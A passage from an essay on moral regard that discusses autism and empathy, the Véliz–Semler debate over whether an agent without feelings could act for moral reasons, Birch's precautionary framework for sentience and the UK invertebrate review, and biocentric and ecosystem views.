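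The objection matters here because regard means considering a being for its own sake, and someone who helps others only to keep the world orderly does not do that. But the objection looks weak as a general account of autistic people. If they simply followed the rules they were given, one would expect them to value authority at least as much as other people do. Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) found that autistic participants gave less support to "binding" moral values, which usually include loyalty, authority and purity. Jefferson and Sifferd suggest that autistic people often hold to a rule because they are less willing to make convenient exceptions. They mention Greta Thunberg, who finds it strange that non-autistic people say climate change matters and then behave as if it didn't. Sinclair had no rule to follow in the situation and was trying to find one.

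Even if McGeer is right, premise A is doubtful. She thinks many autistic people become true moral agents because of their strong feelings about order and structure. This fits Hume's claim that reason needs a passion, but the passion here doesn't come from sharing another person's feelings.

### The double empathy problem

According to *Cognitive Explanations of Autism*, a chapter of the book *Towards an Ethics of Autism*, the sociologist Damian Milton holds that people who experience the world very differently have trouble empathising with each other. This is the "double empathy problem". Milton objects to treating empathy as something autistic people lack. Researchers noticed only half of the problem because they tested how well autistic people understood non-autistic people and attributed any failure to the autistic person.

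Some evidence supports Milton. *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a review, reports that non-autistic people struggle to understand autistic people's mental states, and that this might lead them to form worse impressions of autistic people. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, put 143 adults into 36 groups of four and gave each group five minutes to build a tower. All-autistic groups rated the experience as friendlier and more enjoyable than mixed groups did. Milton would expect this result, but such a short task can't show much about empathy, which is also different from rapport.

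Milton's view undermines Kennett's claim that autistic people lack empathy and also suggests another argument against premise A. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) sets out the argument, found in Deborah Barnbaum's book *The Ethics of Autism*, that autistic people are deficient moral agents because moral agency requires empathy. It then applies the same reasoning to non-autistic people. If moral concern for people requires feeling with them, many non-autistic people have no moral concern for autistic people. That may be true of some, but a teacher who often misreads an autistic pupil, knows it, and keeps asking him what would help plainly has regard for him.

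Jefferson and Sifferd argue that when two people think very differently, both have a duty to make up for their difficulty reading each other. The autistic actor Rick Glassman tells people to say so if he is annoying them, because he won't pick up on hints. An octopus keeper can't make that arrangement with her animal. This limits what she can find out, but her motive for finding out may be just as strong.

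Some simpler counterexamples to premise A don't depend on research about autism. Driver discusses one of Slote's, in which a person has terminal cancer and doesn't know it. A friend who knows may feel sad for them, but they aren't sad, so the friend has no sadness to share. Driver also describes a doctor deciding which casualties to treat first, who must suppress what he would otherwise feel with his patients to be able to treat them at all. Likewise, a keeper who discovers that copper is slowly leaking into the tank can want the leak fixed for the octopus's sake before the octopus feels anything.

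So premise A is false, at least for humans, and the motive argument fails as it stands. But everyone in these examples has feelings. The friend is sad, the doctor has suppressed his distress for the moment, and the keeper presumably knows what it is like to be ill. The examples therefore don't show whether an agent with no feelings at all could have regard for anyone.

### Véliz on agents that have never felt pain

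Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that it could not. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity and protect the vulnerable without ever feeling compassion or guilt, and compares them with the algorithms that select job candidates or assess defendants.

1. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to understand why the reason matters.
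2. To understand why someone's pain matters, an agent has to know what pain is like.
3. An agent that has never felt anything does not know what pain is like.
4. So it cannot act for the reason that something hurts someone.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the reason she gave, since it has never felt pain and has no idea what she is complaining about. Such an agent's values would be items on a list, with numbers for their importance. Véliz calls her view Humean because she thinks an agent with no feelings would have nothing to motivate it.

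Véliz concedes that an agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since a person who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. Some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough, and a human keeper easily has that. Her argument applies only to a protector that has never felt anything good or bad, so it doesn't support the claim that people cannot have regard for octopuses, bats or anything else whose experiences they can't imagine.

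Véliz also warns that rules can be mere *proxies* for moral reasons, stand-ins that usually go along with them. A programmer might try to stop a machine from causing suffering by forbidding it to make people frown or cry. That rule would fail when the machine had to vaccinate a child, because the injection might make the child cry. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but other unforeseen cases would come up, and the machine would still be avoiding tears rather than suffering.

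### Semler's reply

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) asks which abilities an agent needs to act for moral reasons and argues that each is possible without conscious experience.

One question is whether an agent without experience can have moral concepts. Véliz would say that it cannot properly have the concept of pain. Semler replies that there are two concepts of pain, a first-person one that includes what pain feels like and a third-person one that people use to think about someone else's pain. The third-person concept includes the knowledge that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. An agent with only this concept would be missing something, but nobody has every part of a concept. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough. The agent would know enough about pain to work out what it owes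 to other people.

Another ability is responding to moral reasons, which Semler divides into three steps. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower, harmless one. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick route, and change his plans because of it. People often notice such things through their feelings, but they can also do so by being told or by applying a definition. Semler thinks the source of the information doesn't matter as long as the agent gets it.

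The agent also has to understand *why* an action is wrong. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities this involves. Someone who understands why lying to a patient is wrong can follow another person's explanation, put it into her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. These are all reasoning abilities, and a zombie could have them. If it had harmed someone, it could explain what it did wrong and offer to compensate the victim.

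Semler then challenges Véliz's concession. If having had a headache is enough for understanding labour pain, the headache can't contribute much to that understanding. A woman does not understand depression just because she has been sad now and then, and a depressed friend might resent her for claiming to. She has to learn about it from people who have had it. Semler also argues that people understand that it is wrong to make octopuses suffer, and why, even though they can't fathom what the suffering is like.

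The octopus example is less effective than it looks because the people in it have all felt pain, which is all Véliz requires. Semler accepts that the examples share this weakness, and that the argument is partly speculative because no agent with moral understanding but without consciousness exists yet. Semler concludes that Véliz needs to explain what the small amount of experience contributes.

### Where each argument is strongest

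Semler has the stronger argument about knowledge. Semler's agent could run a burns ward for the same reasons that the second Mary, who had never felt pain, could. But Véliz's small amount of experience would still help when an animal can't report how it feels, because a person who has felt pain can draw on her own life. An agent without experiences would have to rely on what it learned from those who have them. That knowledge may be perfectly good, but it is likely to reach its limits sooner with unfamiliar beings.

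Véliz's warning about proxies is sound, but Semler also has a good answer to it. An agent without experiences need not work from a rulebook, and if it does, the rulebook causes the problem. Agents with experiences make the same mistake, so the warning applies to every protector. A manager who rewards keepers for calm animals and ends up with sedated ones has felt pain and fear, but has still confused a sign of welfare with welfare itself.

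Véliz's argument about motives is stronger. Semler points out that few philosophers think people do everything for their own pleasure, so moral action can't always depend on expecting a good feeling. Semler adds that an agent without experiences could want others to be well off, and might even want this more than anything for itself, since it wouldn't enjoy having its own desires satisfied. All of that seems possible, but Semler concedes that something else would have to motivate such an agent as feelings motivate humans, and doesn't say what it would be or what would keep it in place. Imagining a zombie doesn't answer this, because a zombie behaves like a human by definition.

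Having felt pain does not guarantee moral concern either. Psychopaths feel pain, and Véliz agrees that they are not full moral agents. She says that experience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. That correlation fits her view, but a third trait that blunts both pain and concern could also explain it.

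### The case against empathy

Some critics think a protector would do better without affective empathy. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), compares it to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that people feel empathy more readily for those close or similar to them, and that other emotions, such as anger at injustice, are better at getting people to act.

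Bloom relies partly on an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her life more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who had a stronger claim. Of the participants told to listen objectively, 33% moved her up, compared with 73% of those told to imagine how she felt.

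The experiment shows that imagining one child's feelings can lead people to treat other children unfairly, but it is weaker evidence that feeling *with* the child is the cause. Batson's group measured empathy by asking how sympathetic, compassionate or tender people felt, so the result counts equally against compassion, which Bloom recommends as the alternative. Hume's remedy might have helped, since someone who looked at the waiting list from the general point of view would have thought about the other children too.

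The bias is a more serious problem for beings very unlike the protector. Sheri could talk, and the participants had all once been children. An octopus has no facial expressions that a human can easily read. A protector guided by affective empathy would probably do the most for animals that resemble it and the least for those it understands worst. It might also be wrong about what it shares with them, like the keeper who felt lonely on behalf of a solitary animal.

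A serious objection is that concern without feeling may not last when acting on it requires sacrifice. Kant himself wrote that nature gave people sympathy to accomplish what the thought of duty alone might not. Psychopaths seem to show what happens without sympathy. In a brain-imaging study that Bollard describes, they could pick out pictures of moral violations as well as other people could, but the pictures did not activate their brains' emotional circuits as they did in the others. Psychopaths know the rules, then, but often break them when it suits them. Bollard mentions a seventeen-year-old who understood but refused when his sick mother, visibly in pain, asked him to fetch some things from the shops.

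It is hard to know how much of this is due to missing feelings. Psychopaths are also impulsive and bad at sticking to their own goals, including selfish ones. Someone who can't keep to a plan for his own benefit would presumably break his promises to other people too, whatever he felt for them. Semler makes a similar point, citing work on psychopaths' trouble governing themselves. To test the reply properly, researchers would need an agent that had no feelings but was otherwise steady, and no human is like that.

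Feelings can also fail under pressure. A doctor sorting casualties could not do his job if he felt everything his patients felt, and fear or frustration can make a kind person cruel. The evidence makes it reasonable to distrust a human who feels nothing for those in his power, but it is much less clear how far that distrust should extend to a very different kind of agent.

### Deserving praise and giving protection

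Much of this literature is about when an agent deserves praise or blame. Véliz has a practical reason to care about this, because if people start blaming algorithms for harm, those who designed and deployed them will escape responsibility. Even if she is right that an agent without feelings could never deserve credit for a rescue, a drowning person would have no reason to refuse its help.

The sobbing person in Sinclair's story receives the same comfort whether Sinclair acted from duty, from a wish to behave normally or from a desire to console. Kant would give moral credit only for acting from duty. Anyone who depended on Sinclair would care about the motive for a different reason, since it affects what Sinclair does next time. If everyone else in the room despised the crying person, a helper who wanted to behave normally would leave him alone. A helper who wanted only to stop the tears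 might tell him a comforting lie about his wife's diagnosis.

An agent that felt nothing but had a lasting desire for its octopuses to do well would have regard for them as defined here, whether or not it deserved praise. It would refuse a buyer's offer of money to put more animals in each tank. A keeper who accepts the offer does not protect her animals, even if she cries whenever one dies.

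## Sentience as the ground of regard, and action under doubt

A protector who wants others to do well still has to decide which others count. Many philosophers think every sentient being does. If they are right, a keeper needs to know whether her octopus can feel good or bad, and she can gather evidence about that even if she can't imagine its life. But the evidence won't make her certain, so she has to decide how to treat the animal while she is still uncertain.

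### The argument from sentience

In the 1780s, Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question to ask about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. Peter Singer developed the idea in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Sebo, in *Moral Circle Explosion*, describes the resulting view, called sentientism, which rests on roughly this argument:

1. A being that can have good or bad experiences has an interest in having the good ones and avoiding the bad ones.
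2. If a being has interests, moral agents ought to consider them for its own sake.
3. So every sentient being has moral standing.

The usual defence of step 2 is that the alternatives exclude too much. Someone who thinks only rational beings count has to exclude babies, and someone who thinks only humans count has to explain why a particular set of genes should matter so much. This defence supports the claim that sentience is enough for standing, but it doesn't show that sentience is necessary. Some philosophers think living things without feelings have standing too.

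Singer adds a principle of *equal consideration of interests*, which gives equal interests equal weight, no matter whose they are. It doesn't require treating every animal alike. In Sebo's example, a person who can save either an elephant or a mouse may have reason to choose the elephant because it can suffer more, but a given amount of suffering matters equally in both. The philosopher Shelly Kagan disagrees and thinks the same amount of suffering counts for more in the elephant because it has greater capacities for feeling or acting.

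### What a protector has to know

We can know that an animal has experiences without knowing whether it likes or dislikes them. We can also know that it dislikes something without knowing how that feels to the animal, which is the phenomenal knowledge that Nagel thought humans lack about bats. Regard grounded in sentience requires knowing that an animal has experiences and whether it likes or dislikes them, but it doesn't require phenomenal knowledge. Knowing about likes and dislikes matters because an animal that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would have experiences but, on this argument, no interests.

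*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers at the University of Bordeaux stressed crayfish with electric fields and put them in a maze with light and dark arms. The stressed crayfish became much less willing to enter the light arms. Chlordiazepoxide, a drug used to treat anxiety in humans, made them willing to explore again, while an injection of salt water did not. The drug's effect doesn't prove that crayfish feel anxious, but it suggests that if they feel anything in the maze, it is something bad. Someone who wants to protect crayfish can draw that conclusion without any idea what it is like to be a crayfish avoiding the light.

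Phenomenal knowledge is also little use to someone who wrongly thinks there is nothing to know. Birch describes the case of Kate Bainbridge, who developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. The people treating her presumed she was unconscious, so they never explained her feeding tube. Once she could use a keyboard, she reported that having her airway suctioned through her mouth had been painful and frightening, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it. Her carers had mouths and throats like hers and could easily have imagined how the suction felt, but they failed her because they thought she felt nothing.

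Knowing what another's experience is like might matter more for comparing interests. To apply Singer's principle to an elephant and a mouse, a protector has to judge how much each would suffer, and it is hard to see how she could compare the two without knowing what suffering is like for them. The mouse has moral standing however its suffering compares with the elephant's.

### Birch's precautionary framework

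Birch wants a way to make policy when people disagree about whether a being is sentient and research is unlikely to settle it soon. He begins with what he calls the *zone of reasonable disagreement*, the range of views that deserve serious attention when decisions will change lives. Its ethical views include utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and several religious traditions. On the scientific side, Birch thinks policymakers should take five positions seriously:

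1. Sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have.
2. It requires the neocortex, a part of the brain that only mammals have.
3. Mammals need a neocortex, but other animals, such as birds, may have a structure that does similar work.
4. The midbrain, which is much older in evolutionary terms, can be enough, but only in vertebrates.
5. The midbrain can be enough, and so can structures that do similar work, such as the central complex in an insect's brain.

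Scientists don't agree on which position is correct, but Birch proposes that they can agree on which ones have enough evidence to influence policy. He leaves out the theory that sentience requires language, for example, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe vivid experiences from that time.

A being is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions. A being that falls short is an *investigation priority* if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch counts all adult vertebrates and adult insects as candidates, and spiders and nematode worms as investigation priorities.

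His three principles say what follows:

1. People ought at least to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the people responsible do not take proportionate precautions.
2. It is reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate.
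3. Informed, inclusive and democratic processes should judge what is proportionate, and should return to the question when important new evidence appears.

A cook who doubts that crabs feel anything still can't ignore the risk that boiling them alive could make them suffer, because there is enough evidence to consider crabs candidates for sentience. But candidacy doesn't guarantee any particular protection. Birch imagines scientists finding enough evidence to make dust mites candidates. A society might still conclude that nothing it could do for them would be proportionate.

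### Who decides what is proportionate

Birch suggests giving the question to a panel of about 150 citizens chosen at random, with adjustments to make the panel representative. Experts would estimate the effects of each option, and the citizens would make the value judgements by applying four tests to each proposal, such as one requiring restaurants to stun crabs electrically before boiling them.

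- *Permissibility in principle*: would the rule violate anyone's basic rights or depart too far from shared values?
- *Adequacy*: would stunning reduce the risk of suffering to an acceptable level or, failing that, by as much as any permissible option could?
- *Reasonable necessity*: would it impose costs on restaurants beyond what is needed for that reduction?
- *Consistency*: does it fit with how the law treats other animals, and if not, is there a good reason for the difference?

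Birch doesn't want experts to decide alone, because their advice can contain value judgements that nobody else has examined. When scientists advised the British government to close schools in March 2020, they were implicitly judging that the harm to children was worth accepting to keep hospitals from running out of intensive-care beds. They may have been right, but Birch thinks this judgement wasn't a scientific one.

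The panel's members would all be human, though they could add representatives of affected groups, including people to speak for animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, object that adding representatives is optional and that panels would probably still protect established human interests. They also doubt that citizens could learn enough about the science of consciousness in the time available, but they find it unappealing to let politicians or scientists decide without the public.

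### The review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives

Birch had already led a review for the British government on whether a new animal-welfare law should cover two groups of invertebrates. These were the cephalopods, which include octopuses and squid, and the decapods, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and used eight criteria:

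1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors for harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar substances change its response to harm.
5. It weighs threats against possible rewards.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
7. It learns by association, which goes beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
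8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured.

The team rated its confidence that each group of animals met each criterion. High or very high confidence on seven criteria counted as "very strong" evidence of sentience, on five as "strong", and on three as "substantial".

| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
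| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | None of the three |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | None of the three |
| Nautiluses | 1 | None of the three |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | None of the three |

A low score means the evidence is thin. The team never had high confidence that a group failed a criterion, and researchers had barely studied nautiluses or penaeid shrimps, which include the most important farmed species.

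Meeting a criterion doesn't prove sentience either. Hermit crabs seem to weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, presumably without feeling anything.

Birch and colleagues recommended that the law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient. This went well beyond their own grading of the evidence, since a rule requiring animals to meet five criteria would have covered only octopuses and true crabs. They argued that laws protecting vertebrates also generalise from a few well-studied species. Birch explains in his book that they didn't exclude the suborder containing penaeid shrimps because few officials would have known what it was. He now classes those shrimps as investigation priorities. He also thinks the criteria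 focus too much on pain, since an animal might have other good or bad feelings that nobody has tested for.

The government accepted the main recommendation in November 2021. Section 5 of the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod and any decapod, and lets a minister add other invertebrates. The Act's practical effect is modest. According to *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law* (2022), by the animal-welfare charity UFAW, it creates a committee to examine whether the government has properly considered how new policies could harm animals. The Act doesn't prohibit boiling lobsters, although the review had also asked for a ban on boiling decapods alive without stunning wherever a more humane method was available. The review had also asked for cephalopods and decapods to count as animals under the Animal Welfare Act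 2006.

### Weighting by probability

Birch's framework sets a threshold for the evidence. Another approach gives every being some weight, in proportion to the chance that it matters. Sebo argues that someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that plants are sentient shouldn't act as if the chance were zero. One way to set a being's weight is to multiply the chance that it is sentient by the amount of experience it would have if it were. Sebo doesn't commit to this calculation in *Moral Circle Explosion*, but he suggests giving priority to beings that are more likely to matter, other things being equal.

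The two approaches can lead to very different choices. Suppose a farmer can afford either better ventilation for her hens or a soil treatment that spares tiny worms. All numbers in this table are invented.

| | Hens | Worms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of animals | 10,000 | 100 billion |
| Chance that they are sentient | 100% | 0.1% |
| Harm prevented per animal, if sentient | 1 unit | 0.001 units |
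| Expected harm prevented | 10,000 units | 100,000 units |

Weighting by probability favours the worms by ten to one. Birch would first ask what the 0.1% is based on. If it is little more than a guess, the worms aren't sentience candidates, and the farmer should improve the ventilation. The number of worms might make research on them more urgent, but it can't make up for a lack of evidence.

The result also depends heavily on the guessed probability. If the chance is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the worms' total falls to 1,000 units, and the hens' total is ten times as large. Nobody knows enough about worms to tell which probability is closer to the truth. Still, a farmer who refuses to guess and helps the hens has given the worms very little weight anyway, and a defender of the calculation can fairly ask her why.

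Now suppose new research makes the worms candidates, with a 20% chance of sentience. Their expected total rises to 20 million units, 2,000 times the hens'. On Birch's approach, people would have to consider precautions for the worms, but a panel could still put the hens first.

Weighting by probability can protect an individual less than Birch's approach does. If an unresponsive patient had a 20% chance of being able to feel, this weighting would count her pain a fifth as much as another patient's. Birch proposes that doctors read signs of pain in such a patient as they would in anyone else, and give pain relief.

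### Does the framework take sides on consciousness?

The philosopher Farhan Lakhany, in *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), argues that Birch can't both guide action and stay neutral about what consciousness is. Birch counts biopsychism, the view that all living organisms are conscious, as a reasonable view. If a reasonable view is enough to make something a candidate for sentience, then every plant and bacterium is a candidate and the framework can't guide action. If candidacy also requires the kind of scientific evidence Birch asks for, plants and bacteria are excluded, but the framework is no longer neutral because it relies on evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant.

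Birch anticipates part of this objection in his book. He separates what people may reasonably speculate about from what should guide policy now, and he thinks a biopsychist can accept this distinction if she admits that her view is speculative. Doctors already act on a similar distinction when they remove organs from registered donors whose brains have died, even though much of the donor's body is still alive. Courts don't entertain the objection that the living tissue might be conscious.

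That answers a biopsychist who regards her view as a hunch, but not one who thinks that evidence about brains is irrelevant. Birch does take sides against the second, so Lakhany is right that the framework isn't fully neutral. But this is a smaller problem for Birch than it might seem, because the framework is still neutral among the five positions, which disagree about whether birds, fish and insects feel anything.

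Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a harder problem for Birch. Some scientists think they have evidence of sentience in plants, and it isn't clear why that is speculation while a theory based on the midbrain is credible. Birch can reply that the midbrain theories have more evidence, but how much evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement.

### Is five out of eight enough?

*Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) defends treating five of eight criteria as enough for legal protection. It points out that the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds in 1970, when birds would have met only three with high confidence. If that decision was right, it is hard to argue that five is too few. Adult flies and mosquitoes meet six of the criteria, as do adult cockroaches and termites.

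The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1970 law left out birds used in research and agriculture. Covering the remaining birds presumably cost little compared with regulating everyone who farms insects or kills them with pesticides. Fischer and colleagues themselves say that costly precautions need stronger evidence. The comparison therefore supports taking some precautions for insects, but not necessarily expensive ones.

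They also suggest three improvements to the test, mainly to reduce the number of animals that pass without being sentient. One is to score a lack of evidence differently from evidence that an animal lacks a trait, since both currently score zero. Another is to give some criteria more weight. Seeking out a painkiller when injured might earn two points and learning by association only one, because even a cat whose higher brain has been disconnected can learn some simple associations.

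The remaining suggestion is to use evolutionary history. Nobody has studied nociceptors in fleas, but fleas are close relatives of flies, and no insect examined so far completely lacks the genes involved, so it is reasonable to infer that fleas probably have nociceptors too. In other cases, the same approach would make researchers more careful. Most of the evidence on bees, wasps and their relatives comes from fairly large social species, but most species in that group are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps.

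Fischer and colleagues expect these changes to affect which precautions insects should get, but not whether they should get any.

### Tiny chances and enormous numbers

The worm example shows that a very small chance of sentience can outweigh a certainty when the population is large enough, and real populations are much larger than the one in the example. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10 billion billion. If there is a 10% chance that each has a millionth of a human's sentience, insects together would have about a hundred times the moral weight of humanity. Bacteria might outweigh both, even if their chance of sentience is far smaller.

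Sebo mentions that we could ignore chances of sentience below some negligible level. Birch's demand for evidence has a similar effect. Either rule could exclude bacteria but not insects, which Birch already counts as candidates for sentience. In his framework, only the judgement that a precaution would be disproportionate prevents insects from taking priority over people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say that a panel would surely refuse to demolish London to save the insects that die there, but that Birch's principles don't explain why it should refuse.

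One possible explanation is that small harms to many individuals don't always add up to something worse than a great harm to one. Someone might think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as a single agonising death. She could then give each insect's interests equal consideration and still refuse to sum them. But she has to add in some cases, since ten agonising deaths are worse than one, and it is hard to say where the adding should stop. Anyone who weights by probability and adds without limit has to accept that insects might take priority.

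### Knowing what would help

Precaution lowers the amount of evidence a protector needs before she takes a being into account, but it doesn't help her work out which treatment would be better for that being. Birch's second condition for candidacy is therefore that the evidence be rich enough to design precautions. Where the evidence falls short, he recommends urgent research instead of guessing what might help.

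Even good evidence that an animal is sentient can leave open how to protect it. Birch and colleagues recommended storing crabs and lobsters out of water at no more than 8°C, but they couldn't establish what temperature would be too cold. They found that electrical stunning reduces a large decapod's nervous response to boiling water without abolishing it, and concluded that stunning was better than nothing. They were also convinced that nobody could farm octopuses with good welfare. In that case, people can avoid the problem by not farming them.

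A fishing crew could be certain that squid suffer and still not know how to kill a net full of them humanely. European crews kill cephalopods by clubbing them, slicing the brain, turning the body inside out or leaving them to suffocate in a net bag. Birch and colleagues couldn't recommend any of these methods as humane, and they knew of no humane method that was practical on a large commercial scale.

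## Grounds of regard that do not depend on experience

Premise 2 of the information argument is that what is good and bad for a being is how its life feels. Robert Nozick gave a well-known reason to doubt this even for humans. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they lay in a tank. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers takes the example to show that two people with the same experiences can be unequally well off, because one is deceived or because only one gets what she wants.

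If that is right, premise 2 is false as it stands. A defender of the information argument could make the weaker claim that feelings are a large part of how well a life goes, so a protector who knew everything else about a being would still be missing a lot. To answer this argument, she needs some other fact that she can find out and that is enough to guide her in protecting the being. The main candidates are its health, its aims and its relation to her. Some of these would also give moral standing to beings that feel nothing, such as trees.

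### Living things with a good of their own

In *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued that moral consideration can't be limited to sentient beings.

1. Sentience evolved because it helps organisms notice threats to their lives and avoid them.
2. So it seems to be a means to something more important, which is staying alive and healthy.
3. It would be arbitrary to consider only the beings that have this means and ignore others that pursue the same end without it.
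4. So every living thing deserves moral consideration.

Goodpaster admitted that the biology suggests this conclusion without proving it. How a capacity evolved doesn't determine its value. Hearing presumably evolved because it helps animals find food and escape predators, but people who love music don't value hearing only because it keeps them alive. A dying patient has good reason to want morphine even though her pain can no longer protect her life.

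In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor called each organism a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its growth, repair and reproduction work together towards its own survival and flourishing. He pointed out that anyone who learns a butterfly's life cycle and the conditions it needs can say what would benefit or harm it, even if they hesitate to say that it has preferences. He excluded machines because their goals come from the people who design them.

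Taylor thought that people owe wild organisms four duties:

- *Non-maleficence*: do not harm a being that has a good of its own.
- *Non-interference*: leave organisms free to live their own lives, and leave natural ecosystems alone.
- *Fidelity*: do not betray a wild animal's trust, as a hunter does by luring ducks with a decoy.
- *Restitutive justice*: make up for the harm one has done, for example by restoring a habitat.

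Someone could carry out all four without knowing what the other's experience is like. An arborist who knows that heavy machinery compacts the soil and deprives an oak's roots of air can keep the machinery away. A hunter who can predict how ducks will respond to decoys knows enough to avoid deceiving them.

The usual objection is that nobody can harm a plant in a way that matters morally. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings* argues that if an entity can't experience its own good, it is hard to see what makes that good its own. Mending a table doesn't benefit the table, and on this view watering a tree doesn't benefit the tree either.

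The comparison between a tree and a table is weak. A table is in good condition if it suits the people who use it, so if they needed firewood, a broken one would do just as well. But an oak with a fungal disease is unhealthy whatever anyone wants from it. The philosopher Bruckner makes a related distinction. He argues that a being has welfare if it continually produces and renews itself in a way that adapts to its environment, which a tree does but a table doesn't.

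That answers the claim that plants have no good of their own, but it doesn't show that anyone should care about that good, which even a tapeworm has. Taylor accepted that having a good of its own doesn't logically give an organism a claim on anyone. He thought respect for living things would seem fitting to people who believed, among other things, that all living things depend on one another and that humans are not inherently superior. But a farmer who doubts that he has any duties to weeds will probably also suspect that he is superior to them, so Taylor's argument may persuade few people who don't already agree with him.

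Animal Ethics also argues that the view forbids too much. Treating an infected animal with antibiotics kills huge numbers of bacteria, so a vet who respected all life equally would let the animal die. Taylor allowed people to kill organisms that endanger them, which would permit treating human patients. But he also thought that all organisms had the same inherent worth, so it is less clear what would allow a vet to treat a dog.

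Goodpaster offers a better reply by distinguishing whether a being deserves consideration from how much weight it should get. Bacteria could deserve some consideration and still count for almost nothing when weighed against a dog. Animal Ethics rejects combining life and sentience as criteria, arguing that adding an unsound view to a sound one makes the combination unsound. This assumes that merely being alive counts for nothing, which is the point in dispute. Still, if the dog outweighs the bacteria because it can suffer, then sentience settles most of the practical questions, and being alive matters mainly when no sentient being's interests are at stake.

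### Korsgaard on valuing one's own good

Christine Korsgaard's *Fellow Creatures* (2018) begins with the importance that people already give to their own lives. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, discusses her argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. People who pursue what is good for them think that others ought not to interfere.
2. They therefore treat it as absolutely good, meaning good from everyone's point of view.
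3. They can't justify this by pointing to anything special about themselves. They can only say that they are beings for whom things can be good or bad.
4. Other animals are also beings for whom things can be good or bad.
5. So people are committed to treating what is good for other animals as absolutely good.

Godfrey-Smith objects that when everyone recognises something as good, this can mean either that everyone agrees it is good for anyone in a given situation or that everyone has a reason to help bring it about. A chess player can agree that winning would be good for anyone in her opponent's place, but this gives her no reason to lose.

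Korsgaard could reply that people often claim the second kind of goodness. A hiker pinned under a fallen branch who shouts for help thinks that the people walking past have a reason to lift it, not merely that anyone in her position would want to get out. If she would be outraged to see them walk on, she would struggle to say that an animal's suffering under the same branch gives nobody a reason to help. The argument has less force against someone who makes no such claims and would shout only because shouting might work.

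Korsgaard's argument relies on consistency rather than affective empathy. If it succeeds, a keeper could have regard for an octopus without sharing its feelings, simply because she takes her own good seriously.

Korsgaard applies the argument only to sentient animals. Martha Nussbaum sets the same limit in *Justice for Animals* (2023), where she describes injustice as wrongly blocking a creature's significant efforts to live its life. Both philosophers hold that sentient animals are owed more than good feelings. Nussbaum's view implies that caging a migratory bird is an injustice to it even if a drug keeps the bird content.

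Godfrey-Smith reasonably asks why both books also require an animal to be sentient if striving is what matters. He thinks agency and experience largely evolved together in animals, though agency may extend somewhat further. If so, requiring sentience would exclude few animals, but it would matter a great deal for a being that had aims and no feelings.

### Ecosystems

Some environmental philosophers give moral standing to whole ecosystems. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), the forester and ecologist Aldo Leopold proposed judging actions by whether they tend to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the "biotic community", which includes soil and water as well as plants and animals. An ecosystem has no inner life, so protecting a marsh doesn't require imagining what it is like to be one. It does require knowing how the marsh's water, plants and animals affect each other.

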